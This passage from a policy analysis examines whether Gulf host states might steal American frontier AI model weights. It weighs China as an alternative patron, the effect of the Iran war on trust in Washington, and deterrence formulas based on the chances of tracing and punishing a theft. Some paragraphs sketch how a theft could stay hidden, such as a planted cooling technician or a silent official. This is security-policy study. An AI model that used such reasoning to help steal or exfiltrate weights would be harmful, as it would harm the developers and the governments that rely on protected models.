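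The break is narrower than Xiao's words suggest. G42 sold its shares in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology firms, but Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the investments had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The state telecoms company e& kept working with Huawei, and in February 2024 the two signed a memorandum covering e&'s data centres. One Emirati strategist told CSIS that a complete separation from China was "anathema". Another official said separation was necessary only in the "isolated part of our economy" that uses sensitive American technology.

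A more serious allegation concerns events before the break. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and then helped China's military. The technology included software to optimise the flight of missiles, and China used it to upgrade two air-to-air missiles, according to sources cited in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. It was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE over the story, but described G42's involvement as unconfirmed.

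The allegation is weak evidence. If accurate, these accounts would show that sensitive software could pass from Abu Dhabi to China's military through an ordinary business relationship. They would not be a precedent for stealing weights, because nothing in them suggests that G42 stole the software. Washington approved 35,000 advanced chips for G42 less than a month after the story appeared.

Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that they were willing to leave Chinese AI because they thought American technology was better. That reason is commercial and may not last. The UAE chose Huawei for much of its 5G network, and the CSIS researchers thought it might turn to Chinese firms again if the United States lost its lead. That lead is now a matter of months in models but much larger in chips.

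### Saudi Arabia's two sets of suppliers

Saudi Arabia never made a comparable break. Huawei opened a cloud data centre in Riyadh in September 2023, after announcing plans to invest $400 million in its Saudi cloud over five years, according to TechNode (2023). The service holds the Saudi regulator's highest class of cloud licence, TahawulTech reports. In May 2026, during the war with Iran, Huawei appointed a local company, GAPP, to distribute its cloud and AI services across the kingdom (Ismail, 2026, *Huawei, GAPP join forces to boost Saudi Arabia’s cloud ecosystem*).

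Amazon's first Saudi cloud region was due to open only in December 2026, according to *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026), a notice from the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT). A Saudi company that lost its American cloud service could therefore move to a Chinese one that has operated in Riyadh for three years. Saudi money has also gone into Chinese AI. In 2024, Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, invested in Zhipu, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, which made the open model GLM-5.3.

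Saudi Arabia keeps its Chinese and American suppliers apart by having different companies deal with them. Humain, which wants Nvidia's chips, has promised American officials not to buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The telecoms company STC has kept Huawei in its 5G network, although the US government has objected since 2019, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*.

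Saudi Arabia could therefore cope better than the UAE with losing American technology, but there are fewer American models there to steal. OpenAI runs recent models on chips in the UAE, while most of the American AI sites in Saudi Arabia are still only planned. Humain, the Saudi state company most likely to have American weights in its own buildings, has given up its Chinese alternative.

### Chips

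In July 2025 Huawei was trying to sell an older AI chip, the Ascend 910B, to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025). It was offering only low thousands of chips, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported, while the two Gulf states had just agreed deals for well over a million American ones. No one had signed a contract yet, and Huawei had found little interest in the UAE, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*.

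A Huawei 910B has roughly an eighth of the rated speed of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Three thousand of them would match the rated speed of about 400 Blackwells, or around 1 percent of what the US government approved for G42 in November 2025. Huawei has since announced better chips, but American controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many it can produce, and Chinese AI companies want them too.

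*If Compute is the New Oil*, which CSIS published shortly before the war, calls China a "viable alternative" for AI infrastructure in the Gulf because it does not tightly regulate chip exports and leads in open models. That assessment is reasonable for a government that needs a few small clusters and good free software, but China could not fill a campus of several gigawatts with chips.

A stolen model would need very little hardware by comparison. Each 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory, so 44 of them could hold a model the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per weight, and 3,000 could hold more than 60 copies. The copies would run slowly, and engineers would first have to adapt software that the developer wrote for other makers' chips. But a small intelligence unit could work within these limits, so a cut in American chip supplies would not stop a government from using the stolen model.

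### Protection and markets

China is a much poorer substitute in defence. It exports long-range air defence missiles, and both Gulf states have bought its armed drones. But American Patriot launchers cannot fire Chinese interceptors, so a country that changed supplier would need years to acquire new launchers and radars and train crews. During that time it would be using up its remaining American missiles. Buying the Chinese system could also bring American penalties, as when the US removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian one. China may also be arming Iran, which Middle East Eye reported had received Chinese air defence missiles after its 2025 ceasefire with Israel.

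China also offers nothing like an American security commitment. Its only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea, and it stations no combat forces in the Gulf. Its influence over Iran is more useful to Gulf states. China bought most of Iran's oil exports before the war, and in 2023 it helped Saudi Arabia and Iran restore diplomatic relations. During the war, Gulf states have asked it to use its economic weight in Tehran. But that influence did not prevent Iran's attacks, and it cannot replace missile defence.

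China could replace the United States most easily as a market. It is already the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023, a third more than in 2021, according to CSIS. It would very probably keep buying Gulf oil if the Gulf states broke with Washington. The Gulf states would find it much harder to find somewhere else to invest their savings. China restricts moving money out of the country, and both Gulf states peg their currencies to the dollar, so their banks need access to the American financial system whoever buys the oil. Beijing also could not replace MGX's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

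| What the United States provides | How far China could replace it |
|---|---|
| Chips for a large AI campus | Hardly at all for now |
| Chips for a small government cluster | Largely |
| AI models | Largely, with open models a few months behind |
| Air defence | Partly, and only after several years |
| A security commitment | No, though it has influence over Iran |
| Buyers for exports | Largely |
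| Investments for national savings | Only a small part |

### What the war did to trust

The war with Iran has made the Gulf states trust American protection less but need it more. It began in late February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Gulf governments had opposed the war. Iran nevertheless launched thousands of drones and missiles at all six Gulf monarchies and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran war transforms Arab Gulf region* (2026).

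Hellyer (2026) writes in *How the Iran War Forced the Gulf to Rethink Its Security* that Gulf leaders felt dragged into the war without warning, consultation or protection, and no longer believed Washington had a coherent strategy for Iran. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum setting out a path to a settlement, but Ya Libnan notes that it did not address the Gulf states' main security concerns. The ceasefire collapsed in July, and Just Security reported that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. In September Milani (2026), in *How will the Iran war reshape the Persian Gulf?*, still wrote of the end of the fighting as being in the future. He expected American predominance in the region to erode and China to see an opportunity.

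Some of the American bases meant to protect the Gulf became targets in this war, and so did American technology. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, Iran said it had attacked cloud computing sites because they supported military operations. Officials in Abu Dhabi might wonder whether Iran would have bombed a data centre full of Huawei equipment, since Iran depends so heavily on Chinese buyers.

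The attacks also showed how much the Gulf depends on American weapons. The UAE intercepted thousands of missiles and drones, largely with systems that only the United States can keep supplied. It also supported the war more openly than its neighbours once the fighting began, which probably helped it get the looser chip rules of July 2026. When Iran buried Khamenei that month, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman sent delegations, while the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain stayed away. The UAE has therefore moved closer to Washington than Saudi Arabia, at least in its public stance on Iran.

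Even the Saudis have mostly looked to countries other than China for new protection. *The Iran War Is Pushing the Gulf Beyond Washington* (2026), by the analyst Brian Hudson, describes a new Saudi security pact with Turkey and Pakistan, and Emirati investment in ports and pipelines that bypass the Strait of Hormuz. Hudson sees no power that could replace the American security umbrella, and warns against confusing hedging with a "strategic divorce". AGSI's *The Gulf’s Shift to Layered Security* similarly describes a combination of stronger armed forces, diplomacy and more partners. In October 2026, Salem argued in *The US will remain central to Gulf and Arab security* that the terms of the relationship had to change but that the United States would stay at the centre of the region's security.

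The Saudi and Emirati governments were still choosing American AI in the autumn. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain announced plans with Nvidia in October to install about 27,000 chips in Saudi Arabia, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. In November, OpenAI signed its agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and state companies.

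The war has also made the Gulf states less valuable to American AI companies. Just Security calculated that an Emirati data centre would probably earn less than one in the United States if the war delayed it by six months, raised construction costs other than computing equipment by 10 percent, and added yearly insurance costs of 0.5 percent of the investment. Washington would then lose less by punishing the Emirates.

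### Washington's patience with Chinese access

On 16 November 2026 the US administration issued rules to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, according to Naharnet's *Trump administration to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). The rules should close part of a gap that Just Security had pointed out in July, when the UAE's new status removed licence conditions against such use.

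Nvidia stopped accepting orders for AI servers bound for four Southeast Asian countries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers to Four SE Asian Nations* (2026). Customers there lost a supplier within days, although nobody had publicly accused their governments of stealing anything.

The Gulf has faced no comparable halt. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rested on agreements between governments, and he did not expect the turmoil to change their direction. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment thought Nvidia would honour its Gulf contracts but probably pay more attention to who uses the chips. Several members of Congress want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. A Gulf government that gave China access to American weights would now face much more suspicion in Washington than it would have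 in the summer.

### How much hedging weakens deterrence

A Chinese alternative reduces the cost of losing the United States, while distrust of Washington makes that loss seem likely whatever the ruler does. A small extension of the earlier insurance calculation, which weighed the value of a copy (V) against that of the American relationship (L), allows a comparison of the two. As before, p is the chance of abandonment and q the chance that a theft causes a break. If China could replace a share s of the relationship, theft pays when

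V / L > (1 − p) × q × (1 − s) / p.

In the earlier example, with p at 10 percent and q at 20 percent, the copy had to be worth 1.8 times the relationship. If China could replace 30 percent of what the ruler would lose, the required value would fall to about 1.3 times. If he instead came to think abandonment was 20 percent likely rather than 10, it would fall to 0.8 times without any help from China. China would have to replace 56 percent of the relationship to lower it that far.

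On these assumptions, the war could weaken deterrence more than extra Chinese chip sales could, because it could reduce Gulf governments' trust in the United States. This risk is probably greater in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE, which the July rule favoured.

A Gulf ruler who already has good Chinese models has less to lose by stealing frontier model weights, but also less to gain.

### Three ways China could be involved

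A Gulf government might steal weights to trade them to Beijing, knowingly let Chinese spies steal them, or steal them for itself after breaking with Washington. Only the first and last are host-state theft. Letting Chinese spies steal the weights would make the government complicit but leave it without a copy.

A Gulf government hedging between Washington and Beijing would gain little by selling China stolen weights. Beijing would need to buy each model only once, and its own developers would probably have something as good within months. Its capable spies might also get the weights without paying. After the sale, Beijing would hold proof of the theft and could threaten to reveal it whenever the two governments disagreed. In return, Beijing could not provide the protection from missiles that the Gulf most needs.

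Chinese pressure on Iran might be an exception. If Iran were attacking Emirati cities and American interceptors were running out, a ruler might offer China a lot in return for that pressure. Even then, offering oil on good terms or a port contract would be safer than offering weights stolen from an American company.

Tolerating a Chinese theft would require much less of a Gulf government. A Chinese agency might place a technician with a firm that services the cooling system. A local official might become suspicious but not tell the American operator, because he wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing or had a relative who did business there. No Emirati would handle the weights, and no senior official would have to give an order. If the theft were discovered, the local official's silence would look like carelessness.

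This is the most plausible of the three, because it needs the fewest people and the least nerve. It also fits what American intelligence already believed about Beijing's interest in G42. An official or a contractor is more likely to choose it than Sheikh Tahnoun is to make it policy, since he removed Chinese equipment when Washington demanded it and his company would lose its chips. Hints like Gannon's suggest that American spies were watching G42's Chinese contacts closely. Huawei's contracts give Chinese companies more staff and friends in Saudi Arabia, but Huawei equipment in a phone network would not by itself decrypt a model's weights.

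Stealing the weights after a break with the United States would be easiest to justify, because the Gulf government would already have lost most of what Washington could take away. The theft would still be difficult, because the American operator could erase the weights first. A Gulf ruler also has strong reasons to avoid such a break while Iran remains a threat.

### Why a hedger might leave the weights alone

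Hedging between the United States and China gets a government better terms only while both powers want its business. According to The Jerusalem Post, supporters of cooperation with the UAE argued in Washington that shutting the country out of American technology would push it towards Beijing. The option of turning to China therefore helped Abu Dhabi get American chips. If Washington caught the UAE stealing weights and broke off relations, the UAE would have no patron but China, and Beijing could charge it more for worse equipment.

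A stolen copy would also be useless for bargaining, because Abu Dhabi could not tell American officials that it had OpenAI's weights. It would gain more influence by telling them about an offer from Huawei, since they may respond with a better one.

This gives a government that hedges between the United States and China a real reason not to steal, but mainly because of the consequences of being caught. A ruler who felt sure the theft would stay secret might think he could have the weights and keep both patrons. If the missile story is true, G42 kept its American partners for at least three years after its software reached Huawei.

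The argument also depends on his being able to keep dealing with both sides. A war over Taiwan might force him to choose, or Congress might demand that Saudi Arabia remove Huawei from its networks before it receives more chips. If he expected to lose US ties anyway, refraining from stealing American model weights would no longer preserve his profitable relations with both sides.

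## How detection and retaliation combine

A ruler deciding whether to steal model weights has to weigh the chances of success, exposure and punishment together. Theft pays when

s × V > q × r × L + C.

Here s is the chance of getting a working copy, and V is what that copy adds to the models the government can use lawfully. The chance that Washington traces the theft to the government is q, and r is the chance that it then punishes the government. L is the loss if it does, and C is the cost of the operation. (In the earlier insurance calculation, q stood for the whole chance that a theft would cause a break, which is q × r here.)

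Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a Gulf state, so all the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the American relationship is worth 100 and punishment would end it, so L = 100. Let q and r both be 0.3, let s be 0.5, and let the operation cost nothing. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9. Because the theft succeeds only half the time, it is worthwhile only if V is more than 18, nearly a fifth of the value of the American relationship.

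| Change from the starting case | V must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Chance of tracing rises to 0.6 | 36 |
| Chance of punishment falls to 0.1 | 6 |
| Chance of success falls to 0.25 | 36 |
| Operation costs 10 | 38 |

Halving the thief's chance of success deters him as much as doubling the chance of tracing him, and it does not depend on Washington's willingness to retaliate. The last row is less realistic than it looks, because 10 on this scale is a tenth of the combined value of American defence, chips and investment, and bribes and a hacking team would cost a tiny fraction of that. C would matter only if opening the hardware took a specialised laboratory and years of work.

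Each figure in the table is a threshold, so a partial improvement may not change a ruler's decision. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift the threshold to 30, which would deter an agency that values the copy at 25 but not one that values it at 40. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where a defender invests in discovering and repairing weaknesses, and an attacker then decides whether to strike. In one case, spending on both cut the expected time under compromise from 0.5 units to about 0.2, but the attacker still did better by attacking.

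### Three situations

While relations are normal, most of an Emirati government can buy the newest models, so its V is close to zero and no threat is needed to deter theft. An intelligence unit that wants to break into foreign networks might put V at 5. The odds in the starting case would easily deter it, but a sceptical ruler might think they are lower. If he put the chance of tracing at 10 percent and the chance of punishment at 25 percent, the threshold would fall to exactly 5.

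The second situation is a cut-off of lawful access. V rises because even the permit office would now benefit from a stolen copy, and L falls because part of the relationship is already lost. With L at 60, the threshold drops to 10.8. V could also rise without a quarrel. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on AI policy, describes American officials as showing some interest in limiting open models and reserving frontier models for trusted partners. If they did both, a Gulf state not counted as a trusted partner would lose its best lawful alternatives at the same time.

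After a cut-off, though, the American operator could erase the weights. If that reduced s to 0.1, V would have to exceed 54. The most dangerous time is therefore probably just before a cut-off that the ruler expects.

In the third situation, the model greatly speeds up AI research. If a copy were worth 60 to Abu Dhabi, the starting odds would fall far short of deterring theft. Washington would need to raise q × r to 0.3, for example by tracing 60 percent of thefts and punishing half of those. If the copy were worth 250, a theft with an even chance of success would bring an expected gain of 125, more than the whole American relationship is worth, so even certain detection and punishment would not deter it. Unless Washington threatened something worse than ending the relationship, only better security would help. With q and r each at 0.3, security would have to push the chance of success below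 4 percent.

No public model is known to be that valuable, and a developer could keep the first such model in the United States. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the government should help protect models from China before their release.

### Stealing the same thing four times

Because a stolen copy soon goes out of date, theft is riskier than the single-theft formula suggests. A government that wants two years' use from copies that each last six months has to steal four times. If Washington traces each theft with a probability of 0.3, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it traces at least one is

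1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

If Washington then makes one decision about the whole series of thefts, with r still at 0.3, the expected penalty is about 23 instead of 9. The two years of use would have to be worth more than about 46 to justify that risk. If weights stayed useful for two years, one theft would be enough and the threshold would be 18.

Treating the attempts as independent probably overstates the chance of a trace, though. A service that has bribed the right technician may use him every time, and if his method is undetectable, repeating it won't expose him. Suppose there is an even chance that the method is undetectable, and that Washington otherwise traces each theft with a probability of 0.6. The average probability of tracing a theft is still 0.3, but the chance of at least one trace in four attempts falls to 49 percent.

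Each theft without consequences should also make the thief more confident that his route is undetectable. In this example, he should think it 71 percent likely after one such theft and be almost sure after four. But Washington may have traced him and said nothing, so he could grow more confident while American intelligence was building a case against him.

### Certainty against severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of tracing, the chance of punishment or the size of the penalty has the same effect. Economists and criminologists have argued for decades about whether real offenders respond equally to all three changes.

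*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what he could get from other uses of his time. A 9 percent chance of losing 100 and an 18 percent chance of losing 50 both have an expected loss of 9. They equally deter someone who is indifferent to risk, but the rarer, larger loss is a stronger deterrent to someone who dislikes risk, and the likelier, smaller loss is a stronger deterrent only to someone who likes it. Judges commonly believed that certainty of punishment deterred better than severity, so Becker inferred that offenders liked risk.

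Becker also saw that catching offenders costs money, while raising a fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders were indifferent to risk, a government could save money by catching very few and fining them enormously. Washington might find that approach tempting, because threatening to end all chip sales is cheaper than guarding every server in Abu Dhabi. But Becker's fines did not hurt whoever imposed them, and ending chip sales would cost American companies billions. A president is less likely to impose such a penalty, so raising L, the size of the penalty, can lower r, the chance that it is imposed.

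Becker's inference depends on the details of the model. An encyclopedia survey on FindLaw notes that some versions let a convicted offender keep part of his gain, and that one alternative to Becker's model does not imply that offenders like risk. Keeping the gain matters a great deal here because a government still has the weights after Washington traces the theft to it, whereas a bank robber normally loses the money when the police catch him. If tracing a theft always meant recovering every copy, the threshold in the starting case would rise from 18 to about 26.

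Research on crime suggests that the chance of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reviewed studies of policing and prison and found that police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest effect. Nagin's later book chapter with the same main title concluded more narrowly that the certainty of being caught deters crime, rather than the severity of what follows. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research institute, adds that there is no evidence that a higher chance of conviction increases deterrence. If states behaved the same way, q would matter more than r.

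There are good reasons to doubt that detection deters governments as it deters individuals. Arrest may deter people because it brings its own penalties, such as shame, a lost job or an angry family, whatever the court decides. A government that American intelligence quietly identifies as the thief may suffer nothing unless the president acts. The nearest equivalent to those penalties for a Gulf state would be a developer withdrawing its models or investors avoiding MGX, and both would have to learn of the theft first.

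Offenders often know little about the sentence for a crime, which is one reason longer sentences deter them poorly. The UAE can use its embassy and American law firms to study what Washington might do, so the size of a penalty could matter more to its government than to an ordinary offender. Researchers also cannot compare hundreds of states under different levels of surveillance, as they can compare cities with more or fewer police.

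The finding that probably transfers best comes from a randomised trial Nagin describes, in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue fines. He concludes that the consequence has to be unpleasant but need not be draconian. The evidence that harsher punishment adds little deterrence mostly concerns people who already faced long sentences, whereas several Gulf governments have faced almost no penalty for past offences. Moving from no penalty to a reliable six-month delay in chip deliveries might therefore deter them more than making the most extreme threat even harsher.

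### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats q and r as separate, but the quality of the evidence affects both. Suppose Washington has a 10 percent chance of getting proof it could publish, which it would act on 70 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance of getting only secret evidence, which it would act on 10 percent of the time. The chance of tracing the theft is then 30 percent, and the overall chance of punishment is still 9 percent. If better spying doubles the chance of secret evidence, q rises to 0.5, but the threshold rises only from 18 to 22. With r fixed at 0.3, the formula would give 30.

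*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several possible attackers and a defender who has only an unreliable clue about who struck. The defender retaliates against a suspect only if the benefit of punishing the attacker outweighs the risk of punishing an innocent party. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and away from the others, so they attack more too. A wave of Chinese thefts could therefore make theft safer for the UAE, but only if the Emirati operation depended less obviously on control of the building.

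Baliga and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind that involved Abu Dhabi. In 1998, the Pentagon discovered that hackers were taking data from military networks through computers there. It initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, only the extra risk from attacking deters an attacker. If an Emirati ruler thought he had a 4 percent chance of being punished for a theft that never happened, only the remaining 5 points of the 9 percent would deter him, and the threshold would fall from 18 to 10. An administration that carelessly accused partners would therefore weaken deterrence as well as offend them.

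The formula also includes only one penalty, but a president can choose from many. Suppose that if Washington traced a theft, there would be a 50 percent chance of a minor penalty worth 5, a 20 percent chance of a chip halt worth 30, and a 5 percent chance of a complete break worth 100. The chance of some penalty would rise from 30 percent in the starting case to 75 percent, but the expected loss after a trace would fall from 30 to 13.5, and the threshold would fall to about 8.

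A ruler's attitude to risk could make theft more or less likely. One who depends on American interceptors to survive an Iranian attack may refuse any chance of losing them, however small, even if theft looks worthwhile on average. But the people who planned the blockade of Qatar seem to have been less cautious.

A ruler may also misjudge the odds of being traced. If the true chance is 0.3 and he believes it is 0.1, his threshold is 6 rather than 18. He would then steal a copy worth between 6 and 18 to him, though a better-informed ruler would not, and the theft would surprise Washington because it had estimated that he was deterred. Secrecy about American detection methods makes this error more likely. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) use another model to show that a defender who can trace attacks only imperfectly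 may still be able to deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate, although the signals are noisy and deterrence works in only some of the model's outcomes.

### What Washington and the companies could change

| Term | Measures | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (s) | Sealed hardware, encryption, control of access to the building | Developers may host more valuable models |
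| Gain from a copy (V) | Dependable lawful access; older models at Gulf sites | Washington gives up some of its power to cut access; customers get weaker models |
| Chance of tracing (q) | Records kept in the United States, independent inspections | Ministries may fear American spying |
| Chance of punishment (r) | Penalties that Congress sets in advance | Less room for a quiet settlement |
| Loss if punished (L) | More chips, models and investment at stake | Washington becomes more reluctant to punish |
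| Cost of the operation (C) | Hardware that is very hard to open | Legitimate repairs become slower and dearer |

Security has the most room to improve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a December Financial Times report that both companies are still at or just below RAND's level 3. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a small pilot to learn what highly secure inference would cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that closing the gaps will require substantial investment in hardware, staff and buildings, although a coordinated effort could make some improvements fairly quickly.

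Better security might also change what developers are willing to send abroad. Gekker and colleagues say one benefit of secure weight modules is that they could allow AI to run in places where today's protection is insufficient. If a module halved the chance of a successful theft, and OpenAI responded by hosting a model worth twice as much to a thief, stealing would be as tempting as before.

IAPS also wants the National Security Agency to offer voluntary threat detection to data centres that house frontier weights. In Abu Dhabi, this would put an American spy agency close to the machines that process Emirati officials' queries. It might well detect a theft, but it would also give a ministry a stronger reason to want its own copy of the weights. Emirati officials might find independent inspectors easier to accept. The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test*, which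 is about Chinese access, argues that diplomatic assurances cannot settle the doubts about G42 and that outsiders must be able to verify its operations, ownership and partnerships. The same checks could uncover signs of theft by the host state if inspectors looked for them.

However, Baliga and colleagues find that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the additional attacks are hard to attribute, because they make it less clear whom to suspect. For a Gulf site, entry records and staff lists that distinguish an Emirati insider from a Chinese hacker may be more useful than another alarm that shows only that data has left.

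Congress could make punishment more likely by taking some of the choice away from the president. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require assessments of who is copying American models, create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill targets distillation, mainly by Chinese companies, and might not cover weights copied from a server in Abu Dhabi. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that it would also let the president decide whether to impose the heaviest sanctions. But a similar law on weight theft would at least make it harder for an administration to avoid imposing a penalty by never reaching a finding, which is how officials have avoided penalties over misused American weapons.

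In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a defender does better by committing to a response in advance, but should sometimes retaliate less when the evidence is ambiguous, so a law that punished every suspected theft would go too far. The defender should be toughest on the attackers it can most easily deter, those whose attacks are easy to trace or who respond strongly to extra punishment. A Gulf host that used its control of the data center to steal weights fits that description better than China does. For Chinese distillation, Just Security recommends escalating in phases through several kinds of sanctions. A similar approach to a Gulf partner would give Washington options between a private complaint and a complete break, but a ruler could decide that the weights were worth the early sanctions.

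Many supporters of the Gulf deals would rather raise L, the loss a Gulf state would suffer from US retaliation. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* recommends tying the Gulf states more closely to American technology and directing their capital towards American AI.

But the same ties constrain Washington. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* reports that the Gulf states are counting on this for protection, and Just Security expected the July 2026 rule to increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. If deeper ties raised L from 100 to 150 but halved the chance of punishment to 0.15, the threshold would fall from 18 to 13.5, so the UAE would be less deterred from theft even though it had more to lose.
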